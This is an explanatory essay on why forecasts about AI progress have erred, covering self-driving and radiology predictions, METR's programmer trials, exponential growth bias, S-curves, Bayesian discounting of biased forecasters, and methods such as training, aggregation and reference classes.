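A forecaster's reputation can also depend on which predictions people count. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Yet Marcus reported in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 had been right. Dramatic changes are rare in any one year, so someone who usually predicts that they won't happen can score well and still miss the most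 important one.

### Forecasts that expected too much

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, radiologists still have plenty of work. In 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 of them, about 55% more than in 2016. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also perform procedures and advise other doctors, so a program could read scans better than they do without replacing them.

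Car companies made similar mistakes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives made around 2017. According to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), none of the 18 predictions due by the end of 2025 had come true.

Few forecasters have been as open as Brooks, who published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to score them every year until 2050. But in most of them he predicted that something would not happen before a certain year, and such a prediction can fail only if the event comes early. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. The prediction counts as correct even though Brooks admits that he was far too optimistic.

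Brooks's clearest miss concerns taxis. He predicted that before 2032 no major American city would have a driverless service that picked people up and dropped them off wherever they liked. By his January 2025 update, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt much like this. Brooks doesn't accept that it is driverless, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. A power cut in December 2025 supported his point, because the cars sent so many requests for help at dark traffic lights that the staff couldn't keep up, and stationary Waymos blocked the junctions. Still, passengers were riding in cars with nobody at the wheel, and a fair scorer might call the prediction a miss.

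Brooks also judged himself generously on language models. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as that thing. But language models are an example of deep learning, which is the training of neural networks with many layers.

Brooks has been much more reliable about robots. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he declared early victory for his prediction that no robot would help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. Nobody had yet shown a robot that could do even one of these tasks repeatedly.

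People can misjudge how much AI helps them even after using it. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

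That result soon went out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published its estimates in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought they probably understated the benefit, because many programmers had avoided the trial or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The programmers' belief that AI saved them time, which was wrong in early 2025, may well have been right a year later.

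In an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, Brooks (2017) quotes the futurist Roy Amara's law that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His example is GPS, which the American armed forces started building in 1978 to aim bombs. They nearly cancelled it several times, and it now helps to run power grids and farms. Amara's law fits driverless cars and perhaps radiology, but not the test scores, which forecasters underestimated over periods as short as a year. Brooks's own explanation seems better. He thinks people go wrong by assuming that research, publicity and the large-scale use of a technology all move at the same speed, when their speeds are very different.

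### Exponential growth and S-curves

Shannon wrote in 1963 that most prophecies are far too conservative because people tend to extrapolate "along a straight line", while science and technology tend to grow exponentially. Psychologists call this mistake *exponential growth bias*.

In a 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Someone who added the last increase, 93, five more times would say 613. In tests of this kind, it wasn't unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give a number less than a tenth of the right answer. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow.

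The faster a quantity grows exponentially, the more a straight-line forecast underestimates it. Suppose a quantity is now at 1 and doubles every four months. It will double three times in the next year and reach 8. A year ago it was at 1/8, so it gained 7/8 over the past year. Someone who expects the same gain again will predict about 1.9. After two years the quantity will be at 64, while the straight-line forecast will be at 2.75.

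Some measures of AI do grow like this. The length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time had doubled about every seven months for six years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. METR, which developed the measure, has since found a doubling time of about 3.6 months on a related version.

Test scores can't keep doubling, because they stop at 100%. They tend to follow an S-curve. A test usually has a few easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones, so the score of a steadily improving model rises slowly at first, quickly once it reaches the medium questions, and slowly again when only the hardest are left.

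Odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, are a simple way to describe progress. If p is the share of right answers, the odds are p/(1 − p). When progress is steady, the odds often multiply by the same amount in each period. The table shows a model that starts with 2% of its answers right and doubles its odds every three months.

| Months | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 30 |
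|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% | 72% | 84% | 91% | 95% |

The model improves at the same rate throughout, but its score rises 2 points in the first three months and 17 between months 15 and 18. Someone who looks only at the first few months may think that AI can barely do the task and is hardly improving, while someone who looks only at the last few may think that progress has stalled, when there are just few questions left for the model to get right. Todd admits that he hadn't fully appreciated this in his early forecasts. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like one from 10% to 12%.

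People can also expect exponential growth to last longer than it does. In his essay, Brooks calls this "exponentialism" and gives the example of Apple's iPod. The storage on a $400 model doubled roughly every year until it reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have produced about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Most people didn't need to carry more music than that, so there was little reason to keep doubling the storage.

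### How much of the error this explains

People also underestimate exponential growth in pollution, so exponential growth bias does not come from pride or from imagining that machines think like people. It could explain much of the general public's underestimate of AI, but it is a less convincing explanation for people who forecast carefully.

When Todd made his FrontierMath forecast in August 2025, the best models could solve about a quarter of the problems, up from under 2% nine months earlier. A straight line through those two scores would have reached about 66% by the end of 2026. Even someone whose exponential growth bias led them to expect purely linear growth would therefore have been closer to the truth than Todd, who forecast 32%. Todd's own explanation is that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure about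 halfway between the old trend and the new one.

People who forecast the length of tasks AI could complete similarly seem to have understood that the growth was exponential but expected it to continue at roughly the old rate. Around the time they made their forecasts, AI could complete tasks of about half an hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 2.4 hours by the end of 2026, and most forecasters predicted 3 hours.

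This was a reasonable mistake. Many sudden accelerations fade, and a forecaster who had assumed this about hydrogen and carbon capture would have beaten most participants in the 2022 tournament. A forecaster can extend an old trend without being influenced by pride, although pride could make someone more willing to believe in the slower of two trends.

The forecasts about Millennium problems are harder to explain. Researchers had no trend to extend, because no AI had solved any of these problems. They weren't asked for their reasons, but they may have judged the problems by how hard mathematicians find them, which would be using the human yardstick. They may also have been guessing when someone would have a necessary new idea, which Armstrong and Sotala thought almost impossible to predict.

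### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasts still differ by decades. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton reported in November 2026 that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute had polled a panel on when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this would happen this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

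One person could believe both the "as soon as 2027" headline and the 2050 one, because the first gives the early end of a range and the second gives the middle of one. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047.

But some of the disagreement is real. Marcus predicted that artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities, would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Brooks still expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050. Someone who thinks a mind needs to understand its surroundings in this way will be less impressed by a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than someone who thinks intelligence is mostly the ability to solve problems.

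Some of the tournament's AI questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

Most of these dates also depend on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Grace and colleagues told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. But *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. If governments or companies did so, human-level AI could arrive later than forecast even if the forecasters had judged the technology correctly.

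## How far a known bias should change a forecast

People who disagree about the future of AI often explain one another's forecasts by their motives. In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis named this habit "Bulverism", after an imaginary thinker called Ezekiel Bulver. In Lewis's story, the five-year-old Bulver hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man, and Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone.

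Lewis thought people should find out whether a claim is wrong before asking why someone believes it. If a man thinks he has a lot of money in the bank, his friends have to check his sums to tell whether this is wishful thinking, because studying his wishes won't show them. A reader's comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis's complaint that Bulverists, his name for people who skip this check, credit themselves with reasons and their opponents only with causes.

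Philosophers call the more general mistake the *genetic fallacy*, judging a claim only by where it came from. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to connect smoking with cancer, and the tobacco industry later used this history to argue against smoking bans. The argument was bad because overwhelming evidence from elsewhere shows that smoking is harmful.

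Boudry thinks that a belief's origins do matter when such evidence is missing. People at a séance may believe that a spirit is moving the glass on a Ouija board. Psychologists have found that the participants move it themselves, with tiny muscle movements they don't notice. The moving glass was the only evidence for the spirit, so this explanation leaves almost no reason to believe in it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *The Genetic Fallacy*. Someone who can't evaluate a chess move that Deep Blue recommends can decide whether to trust it only by considering how the program works.

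Only some claims about AI can be checked. OpenAI had an obvious financial motive to announce a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but that is no reason to doubt the result, because a computer checked every step of the proof. Nobody can check a chief executive's statement that superintelligence is two years away, so it is reasonable to ask what the speaker stands to gain and how earlier predictions turned out.

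### Putting a number on it

Bayes' rule shows how much a biased opinion is worth. Imagine a critic who has said "not within three years" about 95% of the advances that didn't arrive in that time, but also about 75% of those that did. Someone who gives a new advance a 30% chance then hears the critic say "not within three years". The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing this if the advance will arrive ÷ chance of hearing it if it won't)

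The old odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The fraction in brackets, the likelihood ratio, is 0.75/0.95, or 0.79. Multiplying the two gives new odds of 0.34, a probability of about 25%. The table adds some other imaginary forecasters.

| Forecaster and statement | Says this of advances that arrive | Says this of advances that don't | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased critic: "not within three years" | 75% | 95% | 0.79 | 25% |
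| Biased critic: "within three years" | 25% | 5% | 5 | 68% |
| Discerning critic: "not within three years" | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 9% |
| Biased enthusiast: "within three years" | 95% | 75% | 1.27 | 35% |
| Enthusiast who always says "within three years" | 100% | 100% | 1 | 30% |

The enthusiast who always says "soon" provides no information, so the probability should stay at 30%. The biased critic's "no" is weak evidence against the advance, but never evidence for it. Someone who mistook the biased critic for the discerning one and lowered their estimate to 9% should, on discovering the mistake, go back up to 25%, not to 50% because "he would say that". A biased forecaster is most informative when their forecast goes against their bias. If the biased critic says that an advance *will* arrive within three years, the probability rises from 30% to 68%.

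Adding up biased opinions is risky because they may share a source. If ten biased enthusiasts all said "soon" and had reached their opinions independently, the probability would rise from 30% to 82%. If they had all read the same essay, it should rise to little more than the 35% that one opinion alone justifies.

Hardly anyone has a long enough record to calculate these percentages, and the share of predictions that came true is a poor substitute. If only one advance in ten arrives on time, someone who always says "no" will be right 90% of the time without providing any information, while the biased critic provides some despite being right only 88% of the time. Gary Marcus's 16 correct predictions out of 17 are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often he ruled out things that happened.

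### Motives on every side

Almost anyone with an opinion about AI can be accused of bias. Fisher and Severini (2025) mention several cases in *Making AI Inevitable*. The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed people who warn about AI as naive or as opportunists, such as company bosses who want regulation to keep out competitors. The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres linked optimism about AI to an ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics. Geoffrey Hinton partly attributed his own worries to being "mildly depressed". May, in *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*, accuses intellectuals of condemning AI because it could devalue their skills and lower their status.

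The same motive can usually explain opposite opinions, as the table shows.

| Motive | Why someone might expect too much of AI | Why someone might expect too little |
|---|---|---|
| Pride | Clever people like to think that intelligence can do anything | Clever people don't want a machine to outdo them |
| Fear | Anxious people dwell on disasters | Frightened people would rather not think about it |
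| Money | AI companies and safety groups can both raise more if AI seems powerful | People who compete with AI want customers to doubt it |
| Group loyalty | Their friends work in AI and expect a great deal | Their colleagues dislike big technology companies |
| Love of a dramatic story | A machine takes over the world | A huge bubble bursts |

An accusation of bias is more useful if it identifies a mistake in the argument. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes Richard Susskind, who writes about technology and the professions, on "technological myopia", or judging a technology's long-term potential by the faults of its current version. Anyone can check whether a critic's argument depends on current faults without guessing what the critic feels.

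To avoid accusing people of biases arbitrarily, the AI researcher Andrew Critch chose ones that psychologists had found repeatedly. People tend to overestimate how much control they have, to think themselves less at risk than others, to persist with failing projects and to like things more the more they see them. One review of this last effect covered 208 experiments. Critch argues that these biases could lead developers to believe that a dangerous system is safe. They suit his argument, but an effect that appears reliably in the laboratory may still be small in an AI company. Critch also included people's insensitivity to very large numbers, which he thought could make them overestimate or underestimate the risk.

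The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in his book *Bias* (2022) that good evidence of an opponent's bias is a powerful reason to discount their arguments. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that the opponent may have equally good evidence against you. Psychologists have also found that people notice other people's biases more easily than their own, which they call the "bias blind spot". Kelly suggests that someone who really is unbiased is still in a stronger position to keep their view.

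The reviewer disagrees, and imagines a man called Truenorth who was born with a perfect sense of direction but has no evidence of it. His friends blindfold him, spin him around and ask him to point north. He gets it right ten times, but nobody tells him. The reviewer thinks Truenorth is reliable but no more rational in trusting himself than someone who is guessing. A forecaster who merely feels unbiased is in much the same position, and needs to know how often their past forecasts were right.

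Accusations of bias on both sides don't necessarily cancel out, since one motive may be much stronger than another. But without measuring how strong the motives are, it is hard to justify moving a forecast in either direction, and easier to justify widening its range. Someone whose best guess is 2040, and who suspects that bias has shifted it by ten years in an unknown direction, can keep 2040 but should be less surprised by 2030 or 2050.

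### Different readings of the same history

Some disagreements would remain even if nobody were biased. Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think AI will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They trace the dispute to three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent and whether people could tell, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology will keep growing exponentially.

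The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects exponential growth to continue through one technology after another. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data Kurzweil used, thinks this growth is the steep middle part of an S-curve that will level off. Both kinds of curve have produced bad predictions. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to settle at about 72% of the population. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, it was around 92%.

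A 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity, the progress made for a given amount of research effort, may be halving about every 13 years. Someone who starts from that finding will expect AI research to get harder, while someone who starts from the growing length of tasks that AI can complete will expect it to speed up, and neither needs a hidden motive to reach that view.

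Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have the heavier burden, because they need a favourable answer to all three questions. That is fair to anyone who calls the transformation inevitable, but people who think it merely likely only need exponential growth to last long enough to bring it about. Some of the dispute is also less philosophical than Fisher and Severini suggest. They quote the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that an AI that learns from people won't outperform them, but the Navier–Stokes proof has since shown that it can in mathematics.

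Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, better divides the question by separating what AI could do in principle from how soon it will do it. He considers the view that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, quickly become far more capable than any human, and transform the world shortly afterwards. He is broadly sympathetic to "responsible AI scepticism", his term for the position of people who accept that AI is improving fast and that machines could in principle do whatever people can, but doubt this timetable. One of their reasons is that such drastic changes are rare, so predicting one requires very strong evidence.

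Williams thinks none of the sceptics' reasons is conclusive. He argues that at most they show the believers are wrong about speed and scale, and that the best of them aren't objections to the direction of change. So if believers are too fond of dramatic stories, that may be a reason to move their date from 2030 to 2045, but it is hardly a reason to expect machines to stop improving. Williams also admits that the believers have often been better at forecasting what AI would be able to do. For example, he thinks a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

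### Training and teamwork

Warning people about a bias does little to remove it. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) reviews earlier research and finds that warnings require the fewest resources of any method but are also the least effective. Teaching people a procedure works better. For instance, people who learn to start from how often similar things have happened improve more than people who are only told that they tend to ignore that frequency.

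The best evidence comes from a tournament funded by an American intelligence agency, in which five university teams competed to predict world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the winning team's experiments during the first two years. The team randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in groups, with or without about 45 minutes of training in how to use reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

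The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the result. Scores range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). A forecaster who gives something a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The table shows average scores in the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
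|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, and the researchers put them in elite teams. Their lead reflects skill as well as teamwork, so it doesn't show how much ordinary people could gain from working in a team.

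Over all four years of the tournament, training improved scores by a modest 6% to 11%. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gives 55% to the correct answer scores about 0.40. A 10% improvement would lower that to 0.36, about the same as the score for giving 58%.

It is also unclear how far these methods help with AI. The tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. One was whether the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. In another tournament, in 2022, superforecasters predicted AI progress years ahead less accurately than domain experts did, and participants' accuracy on short-run questions wasn't correlated with their views on long-run risks.

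### Combining forecasts

Averaging many forecasts reduces random errors but not a shared bias. Suppose a shared bias makes everyone's date for some advance ten years too late, and each person also makes a random error of typically 15 years. One person's date will typically be off by about 18 years, and the average of a hundred people's dates will still be off by about ten.

Collins explains in *Better forecasting* that the winning team in the intelligence tournament gave extra weight to its best forecasters and then made the combined forecast more extreme. The second step makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If several people each have a different reason to give something a 70% chance, their reasons together may justify more than 70%. One simple method is to square the odds, which turns 70% into 84%.

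Squaring the odds of a combined forecast makes the error worse if the forecasters have all made the same mistake. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching Olympiad gold by 2025, which it did. Squaring the odds would have cut that chance to about 0.06%. Combining forecasts did help in the 2022 tournament, which included AI questions, but the combined forecasts were no better than trend extrapolation.

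### Choosing a reference class

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) cites evidence that using a reference class improves predictions in at least some fields. It also describes how using one can produce a bad prediction. In 1955 four researchers proposed a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College, in which ten people would try to make significant progress on problems such as getting machines to use language. The paper suggests that the organisers were confident because they had solved many hard technical problems before and thought these looked similar. Hubert Dreyfus based his prediction on AI's own short history, in which early successes were followed by disappointment. His prediction was much better than the organisers', even though he had no expertise in AI and they had a great deal.

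Armstrong and colleagues propose testing such comparisons by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still hold. The economist Robin Hanson used the timing of earlier revolutions, such as farming and industry, to estimate when the next would come. But if Europe had had little coal, the industrial revolution might have come much later, and the same method would have given a different date. Moore's law, the steady growth in transistor count per chip, passes the test more easily because it depends on many engineers working in many places. Nobody has shown that forecasts passing this test are more accurate.

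An unprecedented event has no close reference class, so forecasters have to use a broader one, and their choice can determine the answer. If farming and industry were the only comparable transformations in the past 10,000 years, the chance of another in any given decade would be about 0.2%. Someone who treats superintelligence as the continuation of a trend in AI's abilities could reasonably put the chance at about 20%. Trying several reference classes shows how much a forecast depends on this choice, though not which class is right.

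### Deciding in advance and considering the opposite

A forecaster can limit later excuses by writing down beforehand what result would change their mind. The wording has to be exact. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious* (2016) reports that people took "it might happen" to mean anything from a 9% to a 64% chance. A critic who says that AI "might" do a job by 2030 can therefore claim success whatever happens. For a test of ability, the forecaster should also specify conditions that are fair to both people and machines.

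Someone other than the forecaster should score the predictions. Volunteers who assessed Kurzweil's predictions for Armstrong and colleagues found them surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment was very inaccurate. The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus already collect dated AI forecasts with rules for deciding the answer. This makes it easier to find out who was right, but there is little evidence on whether writing down such rules makes people more willing to change their minds.

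There is some experimental evidence that asking people to consider the opposite reduces bias. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. People usually find more faults in the study they dislike and come away more convinced of their original view. Telling participants to be fair and objective made no difference, but the effect disappeared when the psychologists asked them whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Research on similar methods has had mixed results, and there doesn't seem to be a published trial on AI forecasts.

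The question is still easy to apply to AI. A sceptic who welcomed METR's early finding that AI slowed programmers down, or an enthusiast who dismissed it, could ask whether a sample of 16 programmers would have seemed large enough if AI had sped them up.
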